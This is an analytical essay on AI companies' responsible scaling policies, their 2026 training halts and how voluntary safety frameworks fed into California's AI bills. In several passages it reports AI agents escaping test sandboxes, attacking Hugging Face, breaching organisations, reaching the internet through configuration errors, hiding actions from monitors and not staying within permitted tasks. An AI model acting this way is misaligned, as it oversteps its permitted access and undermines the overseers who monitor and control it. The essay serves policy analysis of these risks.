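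A third threshold concerned AI research. If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, Anthropic would have to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. As with bioweapons, Anthropic responded to an unclear result by taking extra precautions rather than stopping.

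### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main thresholds. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, while a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It described the decision in the system card as a precaution.

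Six months later, on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), the company named Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing the model to a limited set of customers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said it would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities.

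The pause on 7 August is the clearest example of a company stopping work because of a threshold. It covered some of the work on one model, and OpenAI started releasing that model less than four weeks later. A good conditional pause should be short if the developer quickly puts adequate safeguards in place. But under the 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI had to halt further development only until it had specified what safeguards a Critical model needed. The company therefore set the standard for resuming and decided when it had met it.

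### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI had loosened its promise before it reached the Critical level. In April 2025 it added a provision to the Preparedness Framework that allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to:

- confirm that the risk landscape had really changed;
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
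- judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

This is narrower than the competitor clause in ARC Evals' template in one respect, because it requires a rival to have released something, which outsiders can usually see. But it sets a low minimum. If every company promises only to be somewhat safer than the least careful one, they can all keep that promise while their standards fall.

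Anthropic made a larger change. In May 2025 it still described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that general promise. The new version separates Anthropic's own plans, which don't depend on what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes in the policy that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the recommendations.

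The remaining commitments to delay are in an appendix. They apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress into one, measured at the 2018 to 2024 pace. In the first scenario, Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

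Anthropic does not say how large a significant lead is. Suppose it is nine months ahead and considers anything above three months significant. If its rivals keep working at their usual pace, it can delay for about six months before the commitment lapses, even if it still can't show the risk is contained. If it is only two months ahead, the commitment never applies.

In the second scenario, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic will then delay until it does at least as well. This commitment does not apply if even one of those competitors can't make such an argument. In the third scenario, a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

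None of these commitments requires a company to delay in a close race with at least one careless competitor, when it is most tempted to continue. Anthropic instead promises disclosure. If it thinks the risk from AI systems like its own is high across the industry, and goes ahead partly because others would create much of that risk anyway, it must publish what it knows about its competitors' safeguards and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. ARC Evals had wanted a company in this position to warn the state authorities too.

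### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others trained and released models with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also thought the later requirements might be impossible for one company to meet. It cited, for example, a RAND report on protecting model weights, which says that security good enough to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time it needed such security, but policymakers had instead come to care more about competitiveness and economic growth.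 The company said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

Karnofsky was more direct about what the old rules would have required. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the company's work so severely that the effect would be similar. He thought Anthropic should do neither, because pausing alone in the political climate of early 2026 would make it look "deluded and over-alarmist" and encourage its rivals. He believed a company in the lead would be more credible if it proposed that everyone stop.

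He also thought the old policy distorted Anthropic's view of its own models. If admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would force a ruinous halt, staff would be under pressure to find that it had not. They could report more honestly if their findings had no automatic consequences. This is a real advantage, but a critic could cite the same pressure as a reason for someone outside the company to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

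### The charge of a broken promise

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some thought safety promises from any AI company were now worthless. Many expected it to keep making some effort, but nothing that would interfere much with its business.

Karnofsky replied to such complaints that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, as other projects he had worked on had. He did not think a promise to pause unilaterally had ever been a good idea. One critic answered that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to remove the if-then structure, and that some had made career decisions because of that structure. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this, but was surprised at how few specific examples he had seen.

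Another critic argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing if a condition is met when it can change the commitment at any time. A defender of the original policy replied that its text stated the conditions for a pause very clearly, and that changing the text later was a separate matter. The reply is correct about the text, but people relied on the policy to predict what Anthropic would do, and for that, how easily the company could change the conditions mattered as much as how clearly it had written them.

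The timing strengthens the criticism. Anthropic dropped the rule when its leaders saw a good chance that the rule would soon require a long and expensive halt. Karnofsky said that he did not think existing models posed a high risk, that the change was not a response to such a risk, and that he would have made it sooner if he could. Even so, Anthropic decided that the promise had been a mistake the first time that keeping it looked likely to be very expensive.

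Some objected to the reasoning itself. One commenter pointed out that a developer is cautious only if it acts cautiously, so a company that speeds up to keep pace with a careless rival can't justify this by saying that a cautious company should stay in front.

### The halts of 2026

Later that year both companies stopped some of their work, in several cases after events that neither had planned for. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test of their hacking abilities and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests.

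| Date | What stopped | For how long | What triggered it | Did a written threshold require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI: internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls | Until the work met them | Possible Critical ability in cybersecurity | Largely, since Critical models need safeguards during development |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI: some training of its latest models | Two weeks, and until 28 August for its largest planned run | The attack on Hugging Face | Not clearly, though OpenAI was also preparing for Critical |
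| Announced 31 August | Anthropic: hacking tests by outside evaluators, and riskier kinds of training | Several weeks for the training | Came after the breaches during tests | No |
| 20 September | OpenAI: training and much other use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model gained limited internet access | No |
| Reported 28 September | OpenAI: the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | The model did not reliably stay within its permitted tasks | No capability threshold was reported |
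| 30 November | Anthropic: general release of new advanced models, and early training of the next one | At least six weeks for the training | The company wanted better safeguards first | No |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, TIME, 2026) linked the August pause to an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI moved resources to safety during the pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the halted work as reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release. In reinforcement learning, a model is rewarded for doing tasks well.

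In September a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. In response, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems. They found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. The company fixed the flaws and restarted training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This statement does not rule out routes that were harder to exploit.

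Half of these halts were responses to incidents, which the 2023 policies covered relatively little. In these three cases, the companies learned about the danger because their models had already done something they should not have. The companies' responses are encouraging, but an RSP was supposed to give them a reason to stop before any harm occurred.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra fits the original idea better. Internal tests found a problem with what the model was inclined to do, rather than with its capabilities. In 2023 Hubinger thought nobody yet knew how to test for such tendencies reliably. OpenAI's tests may not have been reliable, but the company acted on a bad result. By late November it had released newer models, which thezvi calls Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 in *AI #196*.

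### Anthropic's November delay

Amodei announced Anthropic's latest halt in an essay on 30 November. The company moved the start of pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Amodei called the delay a proactive step, not a reaction to a safety or security problem.

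Anthropic said it would use the time to reorganise its staff and strengthen its security. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following. The company was also training sensitive models on isolated computers to make the weights harder to steal, and had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei acknowledged would make up for some of the delay.

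Anthropic's policy did not require this halt. In April the company had clarified that it could pause whenever it thought that appropriate, even if the policy did not require it to. In February Karnofsky had said that a pause by one company might sometimes be a good idea, but that he could not define the circumstances well enough to commit to pausing in them. The November delay fits his position. It also shows a drawback of that position, which is that outsiders can't use the policy to predict such delays.

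### From scaling policies to "pacing"

By then, leaders of AI companies had begun to talk about controlling the speed of development as well as responding to dangerous capabilities. In July many people signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One critic thought the statement was so vague that a company could sign it without contradicting anything it was visibly doing. By contrast, a company that signed the March 2023 letter and kept training a system more powerful than GPT-4 would plainly have been going against it.

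Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was more specific. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, summarises its three steps:

1. Companies give embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside the company, access similar to an employee's.
2. Democratic governments and the industry work together to govern the pace of AI.
3. The United States seeks international coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls.

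Anthropic committed to the first step alone and has since begun working with such evaluators. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September called for similar steps. Embedded evaluators would address one of the main complaints about the 2023 policy, that Anthropic would mostly check its own work. The other two steps depend on governments, as did the March letter's proposal for a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop voluntarily.

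The November essay goes further by proposing "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human involvement. Anthropic has introduced a small version of this, a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for research on future models. The wait applies regardless of test results, unlike the conditions in an RSP. In its October roadmap, Anthropic also promised a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

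Amodei still opposes a general halt or pause in AI development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. In October 2023 he presented Anthropic's policy as one that slowed the company only where absolutely necessary, but three years later he thinks developers need to slow down even when no threshold obliges them to. This brings him closer to the people who signed the March letter, although they wanted every leading laboratory to stop for at least six months and he has delayed one company's training for about six weeks.

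Amodei adds that if Anthropic came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". This is still a conditional pause, but the condition is now what the company's leaders believe, which no test result or outside body can establish.

On the same day, OpenAI proposed something closer to the original RSPs. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) describes an essay by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that calls for shared thresholds which no developer should pass without showing that it has sufficient safeguards. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and the first threshold would depend mainly on whether people could still monitor the models. If the other developers agreed to these standards, a cautious company would not fall behind by following them, which would remove the main excuse for a competitor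 clause.

### Two readings of the record

The halts show that competition and investors do not make every pause impossible, as someone who supported RSPs in 2023 can point out. When Pichai declined to commit to a pause, he asked what stopping would mean if others did not. OpenAI has now stopped training its most capable models, at what it calls "a real competitive cost", without a law or a matching promise from its rivals. Anthropic delayed its next model less than two weeks after its shares began trading. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune, in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, that the shares rose on the news.

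The share price is weak evidence for anything more, because investors may have expected a six-week delay to cost very little. OpenAI's two main training pauses lasted 25 days in total, about a seventh of the time the March letter asked for, and Anthropic's planned delay is a little under a quarter of what the letter asked for. Karnofsky thought the old policy's later requirements could have meant stopping for years, and a company that can afford to stop for six weeks might still refuse to do that.

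The companies also decided for themselves when to restart. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and reported this on 23 October, after training again for twice as long as it had paused. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. If the ability to monitor a model is to be the first shared threshold, someone other than the developer will need to check that ability.

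Amodei admits that being in the lead gives Anthropic more influence over other companies but also speeds up the whole field. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's best safety practices badly inadequate and replies that the company is encouraging others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. Version 3.0 adds to this problem because its main commitment to delay applies only if Anthropic has a significant lead.

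Companies can stop voluntarily, but most of the halts are weak evidence that a written condition will make them do so. The August pause on Astra is the strongest evidence, though it was brief and partial. Anthropic's old policy might have been a much harder test within two years, but the company withdrew the condition first. Its current delay will provide a smaller test in January. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay then if it is not satisfied with its progress on security.

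## Whether voluntary policies led to regulation

OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for themselves how long their 2026 halts would last. The people who devised RSPs had hoped governments would eventually make such decisions, and expected voluntary policies to help make that happen. Critics feared the policies would delay regulation, or lead legislators to write the companies' own standards into law.

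### How a company's policy could become a law

Proponents described four ways in which voluntary policies might help:

- Companies could try out tests and safeguards quickly. METR called the policies a "testbed" for techniques that later rules could adopt, because someone has to work out which tests to run, how often to run them and which safeguards each danger requires.
- Published policies would show legislators what companies already did, and so what a law could reasonably demand.
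- Governments could hire staff who had carried out the policies.
- The broad consensus on conditional pauses that Karnofsky hoped for would give regulation more supporters.

Karnofsky also thought the best possible regulation would be very hard to design. Even the global pause he favoured would be "hugely challenging to design in detail". He wrote that when something is that hard, his first instinct is to hope that someone will attempt part of it, learn what is wrong and try again. He preferred this to putting all hope in regulation that might take a very long time to arrive.

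In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger argued that voluntary commitments have historically been one of the most effective ways to shape regulation, because once 80% of companies have committed, the way to deal with the other 20% is "obvious and straightforward". He had also seen more progress from approaching laboratories first than from approaching governments, though he wanted advocates to do both.

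Hubinger's argument has some merit. Companies that already meet a standard lose little when it becomes law, and they gain if it also binds their rivals. Legislators can point to them as proof that the standard is affordable. But Hubinger gave no example of an industry where this had happened. He explained only how the slowest 20% would catch up, and gave no particular reason for legislators to ask more of the other 80%.

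### How it could delay a law or weaken it

Karnofsky acknowledged that the plan could go wrong in two ways. Governments might see RSPs as sufficient and pass no law, or they might "simply enshrine RSPs into regulation" when they could have done something more ambitious. In the first case, a minister can answer calls for a law by pointing to companies' promises. In the second, legislators judge what is feasible from company documents and end up requiring roughly what the companies already found convenient.

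He thought the overall risk was fairly low. If there were strong political support for rules well beyond what companies wanted, he expected people to treat any industry-backed system as a minimum. Without that support, he thought including conditional pauses in industry standards would be a major benefit, since the alternative might be nothing. He was also uncomfortable opposing an improvement just because someone might mistake it for a full solution.

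The argument that voluntary policies were the best available option, given the lack of support for strict rules, assumes that political support does not depend on what companies do. Critics worried that the public might stop asking for strict rules if it believed companies had the problem under control. The policies would then have helped create the lack of support used to justify them.

The disagreement depends on how voluntary policies change the chances of strict and weak laws, and on how much each law would reduce risk. Suppose, as an invented example, that without voluntary policies there is a 20% chance of a strict law that would halve the risk of a catastrophe, and an 80% chance of no law. On average, the risk falls by 10%. Voluntary policies reduce the chance of the strict law to 15%, but create a 60% chance of a weak law that copies them. The strict law now reduces the risk by 7.5%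 on average, so to make up the other 2.5%, the weak law has to cut the risk by a little over 4% whenever it passes (60% × 4.2% = 2.5%).

A critic could therefore be right that RSPs make strict laws less likely but wrong to oppose RSPs, if even a weak law does some good. If a weak law only produces paperwork, the critic is also right to oppose them. The example leaves out any direct benefit from RSPs, which would strengthen the case for them.

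### The chemical industry's experience

The American chemical industry tried self-regulation after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, created a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices in areas such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies.

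The codes specified what kinds of things companies should do but not how much pollution to cut. Each company chose its own targets and assessed its own progress once a year. The association could expel members but had never expelled one for breaking the codes, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". RSPs closely resemble this approach because AI developers also choose their own thresholds and mostly judge their own compliance.

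In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the business school researchers King and Lenox tested whether the programme had worked. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories had to file with the government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. In 1990, 130 of the companies belonged to the programme.

A simple count of pounds emitted would have been misleading, because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others. King and Lenox therefore weighted each chemical by its toxicity and added up the results for each factory:

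*E* = Σ *w* × *e*

Here *e* is the pounds of a chemical that the factory released and *w* is its toxicity weight. A pound of the most toxic chemicals counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of a relatively harmless one such as isopropyl alcohol. The researchers then estimated how much a factory of the same size in the same branch of the industry would normally emit, and measured how far each factory was above or below that level. They then compared how quickly members and non-members improved from year to year.

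Members tended to be large, well-known companies that polluted more than similar companies. King and Lenox found no evidence that joining made them improve faster. In one analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was not statistically significant in a second analysis, which compared each company with itself over time. The second analysis is a weak test because it can detect an effect only in companies that joined or left during the period.

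Even so, toxicity-weighted emissions from the industry as a whole fell by almost half. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, possibly because the programme drew critics' attention to them, while members continued at about their earlier pace. The results need some caution because the calculations accounted for only a small part of the variation between companies, and members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully.

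King and Lenox thought that without penalties, a shared code could act as a "smoke screen". A company with a poor record can join to look like the others, then do little once the pressure on it eases. They contrasted Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that another researcher had credited with making American reactors safer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backed that institute. The institute twice passed its own assessments to the NRC, which carried out inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

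Responsible Care later became stricter. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a Tuck School of Business article, King writes that after his study the industry added outside verification and a system for disciplining companies that broke the rules. His later research suggested that these changes had helped. King has an obvious interest in crediting his own study with the reform, although he attributes that judgement to a federal government report.

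### How far the comparison carries over

The study measured pollution, not legislation, so it cannot show whether Responsible Care delayed any laws. Nick Basta, writing in the trade press, mentioned the argument that the programme began as a defensive move to "head off an avalanche of regulation", though he thought its later auditing requirements were remarkable. Jennifer Nash observed that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government consider untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking in self-control. Governments are also most likely to regulate these industries, so if a law follows a voluntary code, public distrust may have caused both.

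AI companies look easier to supervise than chemical companies in one respect. There are only a few leading developers, and each publishes a policy under its own name, so outsiders can see that xAI has promised less than Anthropic, whereas the chemical companies in Responsible Care all shared one label. But critics of AI companies have no measure like toxic emissions. King and Lenox could check the chemical industry's claims because a law had already forced factories to publish comparable emissions figures, and they warned that such an investigation would be almost impossible in many other industries.

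AI developers also compete much harder than the electricity companies that ran nuclear plants, because regulation limited competition in the electricity industry. The nuclear example therefore doesn't show that an AI industry body would succeed if a regulator backed it. It does suggest that voluntary standards and regulation can work together, with the industry supplying expertise and the state supplying the power to order a stop. Proponents of RSPs wanted something close to this in the long run, but in 2023 only the voluntary standards existed.

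### California's three bills

The clearest attempt to add regulation to the voluntary policies took place in California. In September 2023, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 294, an intent bill that could not become law in that form but let him collect comments before writing a full one. Its framework would require AI laboratories to "practice responsible scaling", according to his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*.

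Wiener wanted developers to tell the state which dangers they were testing for, what they would do about warning signs, and when they would consider it dangerous to add unpredictable new capabilities. ARC Evals asked nearly the same questions in its template for an RSP. But Wiener also wanted a public body to review the answers and carry out audits, and developers to be liable if they failed to take proper precautions.

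The full bill, SB 1047, went further. The version legislators sent to the governor, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have to write and follow a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had complied. It also had to explain how tests accounted for later modifications to the model, a problem Krueger had raised with Hubinger.

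A developer could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. From 2026 an independent auditor would check compliance every year, and the state's attorney general could sue violators.

SB 1047 still fell short of a pause. Its ban covered release and most other uses of a model, but not training or testing it. The protocol had to describe the conditions for a "full shutdown", which would include stopping training, but the developer would write those conditions. The bill was therefore stricter than RSPs about release and inspection, but like RSPs it left the decision to stop training largely to the companies.

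The California Senate gave the bill its final approval by 29 votes to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The next year Wiener tried again with SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025. Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The table compares the three bills, using the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) for the last column.

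| | SB 294 (2023, outline) | SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | SB 53 (2025, enacted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Plans go to the state | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions |
| Duty to follow it | Not specified | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audit | By a reviewing body, as needed | Yes, every year from 2026 | No, but companies must describe how they use outside assessors |
| Thresholds in the law | None | "Unreasonable risk" of critical harm, with no figure for likelihood | None; each company defines its own |
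| Duty to stop | None; companies say when scaling would be dangerous | No release at unreasonable risk; companies say when they would shut down | None |

The 2025 law contains versions of four of the five components ARC Evals recommended. Companies must describe their thresholds, their safeguards, how they assess models and how they make sure staff follow the rules. The law omits the fifth component, a promise to pause if the safeguards are not ready. The nearest equivalent is a requirement that companies describe how they consider their safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally.

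This sequence fits the critics' prediction that the law would be no stricter than companies' own voluntary policies, but it does not show that those policies caused the stricter bill to fail. Large majorities in the legislature had voted for rules beyond what companies had promised, treating company policies as a minimum, much as Karnofsky expected. The bill failed because Governor Newsom vetoed it, so blaming the policies would require evidence that they influenced his decision.

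### What the law does to a voluntary promise

SB 53 turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. If a company's framework says it will stop training under certain conditions, it must do so or risk a civil penalty. The company also must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following the framework. Before SB 53, critics who thought a company had broken its policy could do little more than complain.

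But the law can also discourage specific promises. Suppose one company writes that it will halt training within a week if a model passes a certain bioweapons test, and another writes that it will "consider appropriate measures". If both continue training after a bad result, the first has broken the law, but the second probably hasn't. A legal penalty therefore adds to the reluctance Habryka described in 2023 to make binding promises. Public criticism encourages specific promises, because everyone can see which company's framework is vaguer.

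A company can also change its framework. If the change is material, the company has 30 days to publish the new version and justify it, according to AGORA's copy of the law. This is weaker than Anthropic's own 2023 rule, which required the company to publish a change before it took effect. If a company would soon have to keep a promise to stop, the duty to publish would not prevent it from removing that promise first.

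Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay are in its RSP, which is separate from its Frontier Compliance Framework. If courts treat only the compliance document as the framework the law requires, those commitments will stay voluntary.

In the example from the comparison with licensing, a half-trained model gives patchy help with biological weapons and has a 20% chance of crossing its developer's threshold. Under SB 1047, the developer could have finished training the model but would have had to decide before release whether the risk was unreasonable, knowing that an auditor and the attorney general might examine the decision. Under SB 53, the developer must follow its own framework, and can continue if the framework doesn't cover early warnings.

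SB 53 does more to inform officials than to restrain companies. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it could soon kill or seriously injure someone.

The definition of an incident is narrow, however. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. An escape like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, would not count as a loss of control unless someone was hurt. It might count as a case of a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happened outside a test meant to provoke it and showed that the risk of a catastrophe was materially higher.

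The public will see little of this information. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. King and Lenox could compare companies by the pounds of toxic chemicals listed in factories' emissions reports. Under California's rules, each company will write descriptions in its own terms, so an outsider may still not be able to tell which developer is running the greater risk.

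### Outside California

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York also has a law on frontier developers, the RAISE Act. Congress could still override state laws by passing a national one. California may let developers report incidents under a federal standard, but only if that standard is roughly as strict as its own. A national law that overrode the states would not have to meet that condition.

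The European Union chose a broader law, the AI Act, and developers can sign an accompanying code of practice to show that they comply. At the start of 2025, the reader who looked back on *RSPs are pauses done right* called the Act the closest thing to a legally enforced RSP. The reader doubted it would last, because the EU has limited leverage over technology companies. The reader also thought some parts might be so unreasonable that companies would have to ignore them or leave the European market. Regulators have been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models only since August 2026, so there has been little time to test these predictions.

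The US federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. In September 2026, three years after the first RSP, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Hubinger had expected company commitments to give governments a basis for "hard regulation", but in this case the government responded to growing concern by asking for more commitments. Karnofsky had worried about this kind of substitution. The accord is weak evidence that earlier voluntary policies caused it, though, since a government that does not want to regulate could have asked for an accord anyway.

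### Whether the policies caused the laws

The best evidence that RSPs influenced legislation is in the opening findings of SB 53. California's legislators say there that major developers have already made publishing safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them report enough to protect the public. They conclude that reporting must become mandatory. Their reasoning closely resembles Hubinger's argument about the 80% and the 20%.

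At most 60% of the Seoul signatories had published a framework by then. California passed a law anyway, which suggests that a few prominent examples matter more to legislators than adoption by a large majority of companies. But the law mainly requires companies to publish a framework and keep to it. A company can comply with a poor framework, so the law only partly answers the doubt about American regulation expressed by the reader who looked back in 2025.

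Voluntary promises also helped Senator Scott Wiener defend SB 1047. When OpenAI opposed it in August 2024, he replied that the bill asked laboratories to formalise safety evaluations they had already publicly committed to, according to a summary of his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024). Such commitments make it hard for a company to argue that the tests are impossible.

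OpenAI's opposition also shows a weakness in Hubinger's reasoning. The company had published a safety framework by then, so it was among those that were supposed to find regulation easy to accept. A law constrains such a company more than its own policy does, because a law brings auditors and possible lawsuits, and the company can't amend it. Companies that have adopted a voluntary standard may therefore support the idea of a law but resist any particular bill.

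The order of events also makes it harder to argue that voluntary policies led to regulation. Wiener's announcement of SB 294 links to a TIME article about the bill dated 13 September 2023, six days before Anthropic published the first RSP. Wiener's office says the bill's drafters consulted Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center. Christiano endorsed the bill, saying that California could hold laboratories accountable "without meaningfully slowing down innovation".

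In California, some of the same people brought the idea to companies and legislators at about the same time, and legislators adopted it without waiting for companies to test it. This is good evidence that advocates of RSPs influenced legislation, but weaker evidence that voluntary policies had to come first. The companies' later experience could still have mattered for SB 53, which Wiener wrote after several frameworks had been in use for a year or more.

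The bills had other causes too. Wiener said that SB 1047 drew heavily on President Biden's executive order on AI and responded to the lack of a federal law, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki. He also argued in 2023 that society had made a mistake by letting social media spread without safeguards. SB 53 put into effect the recommendations of an expert group that Newsom had convened, according to *What They Are Saying*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), lists three advocacy groups as sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

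Even without RSPs, California would therefore probably have considered some kind of AI safety law. It is less likely that the law would have required each developer to set its own thresholds and follow them, because that approach resembles an RSP much more than a licence or an ordinary safety standard.

In Britain the same idea did not lead to a law. On 25 September 2023, the day before ARC Evals published its description of RSPs, technology secretary Michelle Donelan told reporters she hoped the Bletchley summit would produce an agreement on AI safety (LBC, *Tech Secretary hoping for agreement over AI safety ‘smoke alarm’ at summit*, 2023). She wanted countries and companies to agree on "something that we call responsible capability scaling" (AJ Bell, *UK tech secretary aims for deal over AI safety ‘smoke alarm’*). In November she told MPs she had been advocating it as "a kind of smoke alarm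 for AI developers" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023).

The following month, a parliamentary committee asked Donelan whether to expect an AI bill during that session. She said no, then praised Britain's spending on AI safety and the "landmark agreement" on testing models before release, according to a transcript published by UK Parliament. Critics could cite her answer as a clear example of a minister offering voluntary action when asked about a law. But her government had already decided against new AI legislation in March 2023, six months before the first RSP, so the companies' promises cannot have been the original reason for that decision, though they made it easier to defend.
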